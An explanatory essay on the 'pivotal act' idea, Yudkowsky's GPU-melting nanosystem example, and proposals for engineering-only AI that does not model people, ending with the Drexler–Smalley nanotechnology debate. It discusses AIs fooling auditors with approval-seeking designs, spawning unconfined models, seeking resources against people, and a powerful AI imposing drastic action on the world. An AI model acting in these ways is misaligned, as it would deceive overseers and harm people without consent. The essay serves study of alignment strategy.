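# Minimal pivotal acts by engineering-only AI and the GPU-melting example

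## What is a pivotal act, and what was the GPU-melting example for?

In writing about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is a single action that decisively improves humanity's odds of avoiding such a catastrophe. The term usually means using a very powerful AI to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. His best-known example is a swarm of microscopic machines that melts every GPU on Earth. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips used to train and run most large AI models, but people in this debate use the word loosely for any AI chip. Yudkowsky says he does not advocate melting them.

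The GPU-melting example drew attention partly because of the kind of AI it seems to require. Designing tiny machines is a problem in chemistry and engineering, so on the face of it an AI could solve it without a human model, meaning whatever in an AI lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or will do. An engineering-only AI might be safer to build, since a system that cannot predict people should be less able to deceive or manipulate them. Yudkowsky calls a task-performing AI under such a restriction a "behaviorist genie". Whether such an AI could carry out a pivotal act alone depends a good deal on what counts as a pivotal act and on why anyone thinks the world needs one.

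### Why one safe AI might not be enough

Researchers call an AI aligned when it pursues what its operators intend, without harmful side effects. Yudkowsky expects that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broad abilities that match or exceed those of the human mind, would by default be misaligned and would kill everyone once it was capable enough. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of a list of dangers he first published in June 2022, summarizes the reasoning. Intelligence can serve almost any goal, so an intelligent AI won't necessarily be kind, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI smarter than its makers the goals they intend. Almost any goal also gives an AI a reason to gather resources and keep people from interfering, so an AI that is merely indifferent to people is dangerous.

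Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, disagreed about how hard alignment would be in a written conversation on 5 September 2021, moderated by Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky thought it would be extremely difficult. Ngo thought a wide range of difficulty was possible but was more hopeful overall, partly because he expected AI systems to eventually do most of the alignment work.

Suppose, though, that one careful developer gets alignment right but its competitors don't. In his 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, weaker and weaker actors, with a shrinking share of the world's computing power, become able to build AI that could destroy the world. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too. In his view, an agreement among the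 strongest developers to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

The chance that every developer gets alignment right can fall quickly as the number of developers grows. If six developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance, the chance that all six succeeded would be 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. Yudkowsky would think 90 per cent far too high. But the developers may not be independent, since a leader with a working method could publish it and the rest might copy it. The argument therefore works only if some developers are careless, or if the method is slow or expensive enough that a developer in a hurry skips it.

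The argument also depends on rivals arriving soon, and estimates of how soon vary. In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky gave a window of three months to two years in which only a few actors would have AGI, and he called that the best case. In *AGI Ruin* he speaks of a rival six months behind, and in one place of "six months or three years". He gives no calculation for these estimates. Other writers share the worry but not the numbers. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* assumes that a team which delays deployment will probably see someone less careful go first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns about rivalry between states and about dangerous AI capabilities spreading to rogue actors. It seems safe to assume that rivals would follow, but how quickly is much less certain. The speed matters because a leader with three years would have time to negotiate or share safety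 methods, while one with three months would have time for very little.

The acute risk period is MIRI's term for the time when some actor could build an AI that destroys the world and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future to what would have to happen first. Humanity would need a long, stable period to work out what future it wants. Before that, somebody would have to end the acute risk period, which MIRI expected to require some new technology. It thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was an AGI that carries out assigned tasks, and it expected "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" to be enough. MIRI called this its mainline scenario and acknowledged that there were less likely paths to a good outcome.

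MIRI therefore advised building an AGI with only the capabilities needed for the job, since each extra capability makes alignment harder. The wording caused confusion, so MIRI added a note explaining that "minimal aligned AGI" means an aligned system with minimal capabilities, not a minimally aligned one. Similarly, a minimal pivotal act is the one that requires the least capability and alignment work.

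There is a floor, however. Yudkowsky's stock example of something passively safe, that is, too weak to do great harm whatever it aims at, is a sponge. Building a sponge does nothing about the competitor six months behind. (He goes further and holds that no weak pivotal act exists.)

### The guarded definition

Yudkowsky described the term in 2015 on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. His article *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Almost anything might make some difference in a billion years, so much of the article narrows the definition. Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he asks readers not to stretch it because he expects them to have a motive for doing so.

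Yudkowsky objects to a bait and switch in which someone invokes the largest stakes to justify work that barely affects them. Suppose a funder offers grants for AI safety, and a researcher wants to write a manageable paper about robotic cars and unemployed truck drivers. The researcher can argue that unemployment slows economic growth, that slower growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each link might be true, but trucking is only one of many inputs to economic growth, so the paper would leave the danger from AI roughly where it was.

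Yudkowsky applies the same test to an imaginary AI boxed in so tightly that it can only report whether certain preselected theorems are provable from the standard axioms of set theory. Although this AI would help mathematics, which might in turn help alignment, it wouldn't count as pivotal because nobody has an obvious way to save the world by learning that those theorems are provable. Yudkowsky says that if somebody found one, MIRI would make the device a research priority.

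His contrasting case is an AI that builds a brain scanner and runs fifty researchers as uploads, which are computer emulations of particular people, at ten thousand times normal speed. One calendar month would give them more than eight hundred years of working time. He considers the act pivotal even though the uploads might still fail to solve alignment, because they would not exist without it and because the best strategy afterwards is completely different from the best strategy before.

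Yudkowsky illustrates the distinction by comparing AI development to dealing from a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic, and everything else, from chess programs to voice assistants, is an ordinary card. The dealing continues until an ace turns up or some card stops it. Ordinary cards don't remove the aces from the deck, so it is no comfort that companies will build voice assistants first. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by one per cent isn't pivotal either. A joker, which prevents anyone from ever drawing an ace, would have an enormous effect, though not necessarily a good one.

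Melting the GPUs would not make any AI better aligned. It would interrupt AI development, and its value depends on how long the interruption lasts and what people do with it. In an online discussion in November 2021, a commenter proposed a cruder interruption, a nuclear strike on every chip factory, and Yudkowsky refused to call it pivotal. He wrote that people would rebuild the factories within a generation, or better algorithms would make the surviving chips sufficient. The commenter answered that for anyone who expects AI to kill everybody within six months to two years, a ten-year delay multiplies the time for alignment research by between five and twenty. Yudkowsky said it would count as pivotal if machines melted the large GPU installations and then kept anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, for as long as necessary.

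Usage changed in the same month. Until then, "pivotal" had covered events that destroy the world as well as events that save it, so a hostile AI's takeover was pivotal too. This made it nearly useless to ask how hard the easiest pivotal act would be, since destroying the world looks much easier than saving it. An editor rewrote the Arbital article with Yudkowsky's consent. It now reserves "pivotal act" for good events, calls the bad ones "existential catastrophes", and uses "astronomically significant event" for both. MIRI's index to the 2021 conversations narrows the term further, to actions that keep any future AGI from destroying the world. Most of the later argument uses that narrower sense.

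The conversations made the term popular, and people came to use it loosely despite the guard. In *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022), the forum writer Raemon complained that most people had picked up the phrase from context without reading the article, and that some now applied it to anything that delays AGI for a few years or decades. A commenter pointed out that a delay can qualify if it gives a second plan enough time to produce a good outcome, so six years of delay is enough for a plan that needs six years. Raemon agreed, but said the people he had in mind never had a second plan.

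Other readers disliked the concept itself. One commenter on Raemon's post argued that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages heroics. The commenter said that a commando raid on the control room could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster, but that most reactor safety comes from layers of defence, and expected the same of AI. A defender of the term replied that AGI has no close precedent, and that people following a general rule against heroics would not recognise the exception when it came and would die as a result.

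The deck-of-cards analogy doesn't settle this, because it assumes the defender's view. The deck includes cards that shift the odds by one point, and Yudkowsky dismisses them one at a time. If eighty such cards existed and their effects added up, people could get from 10 per cent red to 90 without a pivotal card. Whether small improvements add up this way is a factual question about AI development that a definition can't settle. Raemon, who was unsure about the framing, suggested that people who reject it should stop using the term instead of weakening its meaning.

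### Melting the GPUs

In the September 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky gave the example as: "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." Nanosystems here are hypothetical machines built with atomic precision using molecular nanotechnology. They copy themselves, so a small first batch could in principle grow until it covered the Earth, and they can work outside a sealed laboratory. Nearly all of the alignment problem is in getting them to melt "only" GPUs, because machines that can find and melt every GPU could presumably melt many other things.

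The 2022 list has a shorter version, "burn all GPUs", in which the same machines track down the chips. MIRI's later edition keeps the example and its disclaimer but changes "pivotal act" to "pivotal use" in this passage, though the older phrase still appears further on.

Yudkowsky used the example for two purposes. One was to show how much power an act needs to stop everybody else. He tests alignment proposals by asking whether they could align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world, which keeps people from claiming success with an AI that is safe only because it is weak. He says many clever-sounding ideas fail at once, either because the system they produce couldn't do anything that powerful or because, if it could, the method would no longer make it easy to align.

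The GPU-melting example also represents how much political outrage a pivotal act would cause, as well as how powerful it would need to be. Yudkowsky believes that every act strong enough to work is outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can propose in public without being considered unacceptable, and he expects that to remain true. Ngo had raised milder possibilities, such as using surveillance to restrict the spread of AGI or persuading world leaders to limit its development. According to Ngo's summary of the reply, which he discussed with Soares and Yudkowsky in the days after the conversation, Yudkowsky thought these were either politically infeasible at the strength required or dependent on an AI with superhuman skill at manipulation.

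The engineering-only idea reflects the same preference for machines over persuasion. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if humanity survived at all, he hoped it would be by having a superintelligence work only on engineering nanosystems. He called that lethally dangerous, but less so than having an AI write AI code or "model human psychology in tremendous detail".

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the power and machine intelligence that someone would need to prevent another developer from destroying the world. He reasons that if it were not an overestimate, burning all GPUs would be the minimal pivotal act, and he could not honestly deny wanting to do it. His denial therefore commits him to the existence of a less demanding act. In 2021 he said that he had one in mind, without saying what it was, and that it was easier to align and also outside the Overton window.

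"Mild" seems slightly at odds with Yudkowsky's remark in the 2021 conversation that the nanosystems would take "tons and tons of alignment work". The two are consistent if "mild" refers only to raw power, where the gap to the unnamed act may be small. The alignment work depends on where the machines have to operate, and the open world is about the worst place for them. In the November discussion, he said that they would have to, among other things, move safely across the Earth's surface, avoid bacteria, leave people and vital infrastructure unharmed, survey the whole planet and find the GPU farms. Somebody would also have to tell them what a GPU is, and commenters asked how a swarm would even recognise a computer. A slight error in specifying any of these tasks could do damage on a planetary scale.

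Rehearsal would also be difficult. A developer who trains an AI on an inexpensive, harmless task can let it fail a million times, but Yudkowsky writes that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs "because people will notice". He calls the example needlessly hard to align because an act with the same effect that kept its machinery in one controlled place would avoid much of this difficulty. He still thinks that any act able to stop half a dozen other AGI builders involves a dangerous level of capability.

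### The disclaimer

Because the example overshoots, Yudkowsky can answer that he isn't proposing it when somebody asks how he dares to. A reader of the 2021 transcript found this answer absurd. "Has this reassured a single concerned person, ever?" the reader asked, arguing that burning all the GPUs would be an act of war and that the act Yudkowsky favours instead is, by his own account, equally extreme.

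Someone replied that it had reassured them. They said that listeners in policy discussions hear a statement's implications as well as its literal content, so a speaker who names a drastic measure seems to be advocating it. They thought a layer of indirection showed that the discussion was theoretical.

I think the reply answers the worry that Yudkowsky is urging somebody to destroy computers, since he says outright that nobody should do this particular thing. It doesn't answer the worry that the builders of a powerful AI might impose something drastic on everyone else, because that is more or less the idea. His public proposals have since become more explicit and rather different. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it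 and research into better algorithms. MIRI (2025) says that technical research was its main focus until about 2022, and that it has since turned to warning about the race to superintelligence.

The secrecy also makes the example less useful as a yardstick. Readers can work out roughly what melting every GPU would involve, but they can't compare it with an act he hasn't described, so they have to take his word that the example only mildly overstates what is required.

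## Why build an AI that does not model people, and can it be done?

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* is an older and more careful version of Yudkowsky's hope that a superintelligence might work only on nanosystems. It describes an AI whose designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. Such an AI might predict that people in a corridor will walk around an obstacle, but not what would persuade one of them to unlock a door. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, and the article compares the restriction to the days when scientists lost prestige by talking about what went on inside people's heads.

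Bostrom calls an AI that carries out orders of limited scope a "genie", as opposed to a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists the behaviorist genie as one kind and suggests it might be able to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

### What the genie may not think about

The restriction covers the AI's users, its programmers, other AIs, alien civilisations and, to some extent, the AI itself.

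Besides manipulation, the restriction is meant to prevent what Yudkowsky calls mindcrime. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, so an AI that simulated thousands of people to predict them might create and delete thousands of beings who can suffer. Another worry is that an AI that reasoned closely about what a distant alien superintelligence wanted might begin to respond to threats or offers it imagined that being making. Finally, an AI with a poor grasp of how minds work, including its own, should find it somewhat harder to redesign itself into something smarter.

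Arbital sketches two ways to build such an AI. In one, the AI has a clean design and may even rewrite itself, but it detects when a problem starts to involve minds and switches to an approved set of crude models. This is hard because the AI must also detect indirect cases, such as electricity demand and road traffic, which depend partly on people. The designers would need a reliable test for whether a computation might be a person. The test could have no loopholes, but it would have to allow enough harmless computation for the AI to work. The AI would also have to preserve the restriction whenever it changed itself.

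Arbital calls this general kind of restriction an epistemic exclusion. Its example is an AI that never knows or wants to know what is in your basement, whatever else it learns about the world. An AI that mapped the house's pipes and wiring would learn a lot about the basement unless something stopped it.

The other design is an AI that does not improve itself, runs on algorithms its builders understand, and has only the abilities they deliberately chose. Human monitors must approve every new subject before the AI may study it, and they never approve human psychology. The builders have to make sure that the AI doesn't model people somewhere they aren't looking, and that the monitors can keep up with the subjects it raises. In Arbital's hypothetical example, the AI raises a new subject that touches on people once per second, or 86,400 times a day. If a monitor needed a minute for each, the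 developer would need 180 monitors working eight-hour shifts without a break.

Arbital claims that leaving people out of an AI's models could plausibly make it much easier to build the AI safely, and that an AI which understood only matter and technology could still do some pivotal things. Few proposed restrictions offer both advantages. Arbital doesn't claim that the restriction would be enough to make an AI safe, since a behaviorist genie would still need most of the theory that any genie needs, including corrigibility, meaning that the AI lets its operators correct it or switch it off. Arbital also doesn't work through an example of a pivotal act that such an AI could do, and it acknowledges that the restriction rules out several obvious ways of teaching an AI what its orders mean.

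### Why ignorance might make an AI easier to check

"Thoughts on Human Models" (2019) makes the fullest argument for AI that does not model people. In it, Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of MIRI asked safety researchers to put more effort into such AI. They worried about methods that learn from human approval, because what people approve of can differ from what they would want on reflection.

Suppose a city asks an AI to design its mass transit system. The planners run the AI on invented city data and get back a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and statistics. A design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design if the AI knows about transport and nothing about planners. But an AI that also knows what planners find convincing may have produced something that merely looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who revises from past exam papers. As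 the student's score rises, it becomes weaker evidence of whether they know the subject.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 designs, of which 200 are good. Auditors approve 90 per cent of the good designs and mistakenly approve 10 per cent of the bad ones. That makes 180 good designs and 80 bad ones, so 69 per cent of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the AI has learned what auditors like, and 60 per cent of the bad designs get through. The auditors then approve the same 180 good designs but 480 bad ones, so only 27 per cent of the approved designs are good. The audit is now only slightly better than picking designs at random, which would give 20 per cent.

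A second auditor helps much more when the AI is ignorant of people than when it knows what auditors like. Suppose the second auditor's mistakes are independent of the first's. If the AI is ignorant of people, 162 good designs and 8 bad ones survive both audits, so 95 per cent of the survivors are good. If the AI knows what auditors like, the same 162 good designs survive along with 288 bad ones, and only 36 per cent are good. The real share would probably be even lower, because an AI that has learned what people in general find convincing would tend to fool both auditors with the same design.

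The numbers are based on the assumption that both AIs produce equally many good designs, which could easily be wrong. An AI that understands passengers might design better transit systems. But it would need to produce 600 good designs out of 1,000, instead of 200, to bring the chance that an approved design is good back up to 69 per cent after a single audit. Knowledge of people might help that much with a bus network, but it's hard to see why it would with a molecular motor. So the argument is strongest for the kind of engineering the GPU-melting example needs, although a 31 per cent chance that an approved design is bad would be far too high for machines that copy themselves in the open air.

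Kumar and Garrabrant concede that building an AI that doesn't model people doesn't remove the problem entirely. When an audit finds a flaw, the developers change the AI and try again, and over many rounds this favours versions that get past the auditors. They consider this pressure weaker than the pressure inside an AI that is itself searching for approval.

They also argue from ordinary programming mistakes, because the behaviour of a buggy AI still depends on what it knows. In their toy example, a developer accidentally reverses the sign of the AI's objective, so that it minimises what it should maximise. An AI meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but if the objective was a detailed description of what people value, the result could be about as bad as possible. Similarly, an AI that correctly cares about what people value gives a hostile outsider something to threaten.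 Kumar and Garrabrant also list mindcrime and the possibility that predicting people, who have goals, will produce parts of the AI that have goals of their own. They think modelling people increases this last risk only slightly.

Garrabrant later changed his account of why human models are dangerous, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, then a safety researcher at DeepMind (transcript in Bensinger, 2021, *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*). He had thought of modelling people as close to manipulating them, but by 2021 he thought the danger depended on whether an overseer could tell the two apart. He said that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that thinks about people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them. If he is right, a ban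 on thinking about people is useful because overseers could enforce it, even though it also forbids much harmless thought.

### What to do with a solved problem

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties with avoiding human models. People usually rely on such models to tell an AI what they want, for instance by training it on their approval. Without them, somebody has to write the task down precisely, and written specifications tend to leave out things people care about. Tasks also contain information about the people who set them. A transit system exists to move passengers, so its specification contains facts about passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever devised it. For some kinds of work, the best approach may also be to copy human reasoning, which might be impossible without learning about humans.

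Another question is what people would do with the results. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how a better future would follow if an AI completely solved atomically precise manufacturing, the ability to build things atom by atom. Giving everyone, or only a few people, a machine that can do this doesn't obviously produce a world that anybody wants.

In the GPU-melting example, the operators choose a target and the AI only has to design the machines. That would leave all the judgement about people to the operators, but some of it may be hard to hand over. A machine can learn to avoid human tissue without learning what anybody believes, but to leave vital infrastructure alone it needs a list of what counts as vital, which depends on what people need. Unless the operators write the full list, the AI has to work some of it out.

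### STEM AI and two later proposals

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, turned the idea into a machine learning proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to check that it never deals with any other subject.

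Hubinger expects that the best possible STEM AI, trained without limit, would probably have goals that conflict with people's, since more resources help with almost any problem. The hope is that a model that never considers the outside world won't develop such goals. But he points out that a model confined to its sandbox could still create another model that is not confined. Developers would have to prevent the AI from running any internal search for plans, or ensure that any such search ignores its long-term consequences. He thinks either might be easier if the AI doesn't model people, because modelling something with goals makes a model more likely to develop goals itself.

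He also asks whether a leading developer could train a STEM AI without losing its lead, and whether the finished AI would do what people want advanced AI for. He thought the first question depended on how hard science problems would be for machine learning compared with language or robotics, which nobody knew in 2020. He calls usefulness perhaps one of the biggest sticking points, since a STEM AI can't do most jobs. It could still be enormously valuable if it solved protein folding or developed nanotechnology, and it might give its owner enough of an advantage to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI.

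Hubinger argues that STEM AI can't help with alignment, because its safety comes from not thinking about people or about aligning AIs with them. This is his most awkward point for a pivotal act, and he says it is true of no other proposal on his list. A STEM AI could therefore speed up technology, including the technology for building dangerous AI, without advancing alignment. Hubinger suggests that developers might reduce the problem by concentrating on applications such as brain emulation, but he is unsure this would work. A developer who used the AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI would avoid the problem while the stop lasted, but would then still have to solve alignment another way.

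More recent proposals with similar-sounding names do model people. Yoshua Bengio proposed a "Scientist AI" in 2025. According to Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, it would form theories from evidence, attach probabilities to them, and answer questions about what another AI's proposed action would do, so that people could block harmful actions. It would not act on the world itself. Its safety comes from not acting, whereas the behaviorist genie's is meant to come from not modeling people. Bengio doesn't spell out how much of the world it should model, but Worden believes he means to include people's minds and societies. Otherwise it would be hard to use as a guardrail, because a system that modeled only physics couldn't warn that a message was about to start a bank run.

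In the paper that introduces the term "Engineer AI", Robert Worden makes modeling people a requirement. He argues that nobody can write a usable theory of how a large neural network behaves, because the theory would amount to a list of billions of connection strengths. Engineers therefore have to surround the network with a controlling system they understand, built from conventional software or explicit symbolic rules. Since much of the harm an AI could do is social, this system must model the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one. It must also represent what the AI and its user both take for granted, or the AI won't reliably understand what the user means.

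Worden and Yudkowsky are trying to solve different problems. Worden's argument seems right for the products he has in mind, which deal with the public. A genie that designs one machine deals with only a few experts, who can do some of the social thinking themselves. But the genie still has to understand its instructions, and Worden's point about shared assumptions applies there too.

### Can an AI follow orders without understanding whoever gives them?

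Yudkowsky argued about this with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, in the comments on Arbital's article on task-directed AGI. Christiano doubted that an AI could follow instructions properly unless it could predict its user well. An instruction such as "do no harm" depends on what the user would call harm, and he saw little hope of defining harm any other way.

Yudkowsky replied that it is plausibly much easier to get a cautious AI to make a burrito with few side effects than to get one to predict what humanity would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. The cautious AI doesn't have to predict which side effects people would mind, because it tries to have as few as possible and reports any large ones it expects, so that the user can decide. It will avoid some harmless effects and ask some needless questions, but that is worthwhile if describing "few side effects"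 is much easier than describing everything people value. Yudkowsky admitted that this is far from trivial, and that a naive version might rearrange the universe to minimise its impact.

Christiano answered with a thought experiment. He imagined a genie that is safe because it consults a person at every important step, then replaced most of the consultations with the AI's prediction of what that person would have said. He claimed that the altered genie could fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if a prediction was wrong. He thought the predictions that matter are easy, because an AI doesn't need a subtle understanding of people to know that they don't want to be killed. Yudkowsky (31 December 2015) accepted the claim only if nothing else changed. He said the person might behave differently after many decisions they never saw, and the AI might find new ways to push the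 person towards a particular answer.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree partly about where catastrophes come from. Christiano expected a mistaken prediction about people to cause ordinary, correctable trouble. Yudkowsky expected a powerful search for approval to find proposals that people would approve and that would then kill them. If Christiano is right, models of people are mostly harmless and very useful, so there is little reason to give them up. On Yudkowsky's view, the less the AI has to predict about people, the less the search can exploit. However, the burrito is an easy case because, unlike with a planet-wide swarm, the work is small and the user can inspect the result.

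### Other objections

A commenter on Arbital's page about the behaviorist genie thought the idea so unlikely to matter that researchers could leave it until they ran out of urgent things to think about. The commenter would be shocked if people gave up that much usefulness for safety. They thought it would happen only after every reasonable way of controlling AI had failed, and only if the world was very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group had taken it over.

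The objection is strong if the genie is a product, because a company selling an AI that can't hold a conversation will lose customers to one selling an AI that can. It is weaker if a developer that already has a lead builds the genie once, for a single purpose. But such a developer would presumably have got its lead by building useful AI, and would have to set that work aside and start again on a restricted system while its rivals caught up.

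The same commenter also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. They argued that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something must be deeply wrong with it, and they expected that fault to cause trouble one way or another. Shah makes a similar point in Bensinger's transcript. He mostly accepts that an AI somewhat smarter than humans would be less risky if it knew nothing about people, because it couldn't successfully betray anyone it didn't understand. For an AI of unlimited intelligence, he finds the STEM version much scarier, since an AI trained to help people might at least be trying to help them. A STEM AI with goals of any kind would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world. It would find people there, learn about them quickly and then act against them.

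Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on the restriction forever. He regards STEM AI as a way to postpone the problem, and people would eventually have to get human values into whatever shapes the future. That fits the pivotal act fairly well, since the act is also meant to gain time. But the AI has to be capable enough to carry out the act without being capable enough to model people from scratch, and nobody knows whether such a level of capability exists.

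Keeping an AI from modelling people also makes it harder to supervise. Researchers can judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results, which helps them catch bad reasoning early, but their feedback teaches the AI about them. Shah conceded this and guessed that such feedback might multiply what a physics AI learns about people by ten, a number he said he had made up. For a sales AI, it would add perhaps one per cent, because selling already requires so much knowledge of people. Without the feedback, an AI finds its own way of reasoning, which may be alien. Garrabrant agreed that this is a serious risk. He argued that it differs from the risk of manipulation, so researchers should work on both, and that far fewer were working on AI without human models.

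Garrabrant's hope requires that developers can train an AI to do general science without human models, that this is much safer, and that such an AI is enough to save the world. He gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small but non-negligible one. Shah was slightly more pessimistic about all three. The main difference was that Shah thought ordinary methods with good human oversight had a decent chance, while Garrabrant did not. Shah did favour steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which doesn't require building a STEM AI.

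A last objection is that intelligence may not divide neatly by subject. A commenter in the forum thread *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library* roughly imitates Yudkowsky's view that one could in principle create a mind that can drive a red car but not a blue one, but that it would be bonkers to expect it. Driving hardly depends on the car's colour, so a mind that learns to drive a red car has also learned to drive a blue one. The commenter's own examples include doing superhuman physics without wanting to take over the world.

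The comparison is less convincing for physics and psychology than for red and blue cars. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, does not model people, and Shah cites it as proof that some superhuman scientific work doesn't require human models. But he would bet against the same approach producing good scientific reasoning in general, because an AI can learn reasoning from people much more easily than it can discover it by itself. An AI that plans experiments, detects its own mistakes and chooses what to investigate next has skills that would work on people as well as on proteins, and it may need only facts about people to model them.

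### Taking people out of the training data

Today's leading AI models are very unlike a behaviorist genie. Developers first train a language model to predict text, nearly all of it written by people, so the model has to learn what people know, want and are likely to say next. Then they adjust it using human judgements of its answers, the kind of training that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. The same models do much of the scientific and mathematical work that Hubinger hoped to get from a separate STEM AI. On the question he left open about training, the evidence so far counts against his proposal, because learning from human language has proved a very effective way to make an AI good at science.

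Developers could try to leave the unwanted knowledge out from the start, and some evidence suggests this works for narrower subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered a training set to remove text that might help someone make biological weapons, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. They tried to restore the knowledge by training the finished models on text about biological threats. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of words), more than ten times better than models given safeguards after training. The filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities.

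This is encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to be ignorant of something, but information about people is much harder to remove than information about biological weapons. Dangerous biology is a small part of the written record, so it can be removed without losing much else. But almost every document contains information about its author. A chemistry paper shows what its writer expected readers to doubt, and computer code has comments and variable names and is written with a user in mind. A filter that removed every trace of people would leave very little text, and a clever model could still learn plenty about people from what a weaker filter left in.

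The experiment also showed a weakness relevant to Shah's worry. The filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in a prompt, so they could still reason about facts they had never learned. An engineering AI that started out ignorant of people could presumably do the same with whatever it later read or observed, and it would be much more capable than a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers would have to control its training data and also everything it sees while working, including the messages in which they tell it what to build.

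The alternative is to train without human text. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest computer-generated virtual worlds, and Garrabrant points to programs that learn Go by playing against themselves. Go has exact rules, so a program can determine who won without human input. Mathematics is similar, and a good physics simulation might let an AI practise engineering in much the same way. But when a listener asked how to build such an AI, Garrabrant said he didn't know how to get from these kinds of problems to something like reliable brain-scanning technology.

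## Could an engineering-only AI design and build such machines?

Even if developers found a way to train such an AI, it would have to design a kind of machine nobody has built, and somebody would have to make the first one. Engineers and chemists were arguing about whether physics allows such machines long before anyone proposed using one on GPUs. K. Eric Drexler, who popularized the word "nanotechnology", described "molecular assemblers" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. These devices would position reactive molecules precisely so that they joined where the designer wanted. Drexler thought assemblers could make an enormous range of products, including more assemblers, and warned in the same book that this made them dangerous.

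### Drexler and Smalley

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, made the best-known objections in a 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*. The article's answer to how soon such robots would arrive was "never". Smalley pictured a robot that places atoms one at a time. He argued that it would need many fingers to control every atom near the reaction, and that there isn't enough room for them. The fingers would also be sticky, so an atom that bonded to one wouldn't always come off in the right spot.

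In an exchange of letters with Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Nanotechnology*, Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. Drexler's machines would bring together whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that assemble proteins, position molecules this way without fingers.

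Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they can't build anything that is unstable in it. Living things don't make steel or silicon crystals, and he asked how a water-based machine could make a laser or a computer memory. He said a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

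Drexler answered by describing a factory in which conveyors would carry molecules to small positioning devices, which would join them into parts, and larger devices would assemble the parts into products. Because the machinery would keep molecules apart until they were in position, it would prevent most unwanted reactions. Drexler also reasoned that a moving part a million times smaller can repeat its motion a million times as often, so a factory's output per kilogram rises by the same factor. He expected engineers to reach such a factory in stages, using each generation of tools to build a more precise one.

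Smalley agreed that a robot arm could push two molecules together and get a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because many atoms have to move in the right way at once. He expected only "a very, very short list" of reactions to work reliably.

Smalley's first objection rules out a machine that Drexler says he never proposed. His second is much better, since a factory with only a few reliable reactions couldn't make all its own parts. But chemists would have to find out by experiment how many reactions are reliable, and neither man had that evidence. Smalley also went too far when he told Drexler that failing to provide a working strategy amounted to admitting the idea could not work. People have often been right that something was possible without knowing how to build it.

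Even if Drexler was right in his debate with Smalley, that would not show that the GPU-melting swarm is possible. He told Smalley that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". They would be desktop machines, supplied with prepared ingredients and controlled by a computer. He later told Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed the subject, that his proposal did not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object. Yudkowsky's example needs machines that find their own materials and copy themselves in the open air, which is much harder than copying themselves in a clean enclosure.

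### What the US review concluded

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) reviewed a related question at Congress's request, and its committee chose to consider Drexler's kind of factory as well. The committee had no doubt that molecules can assemble themselves into useful materials and simple devices, since manufacturers already relied on this. Complex products are harder because mistakes accumulate. Even if each part almost always goes in correctly, a product with enough parts will nearly always contain an error unless something detects and corrects it.

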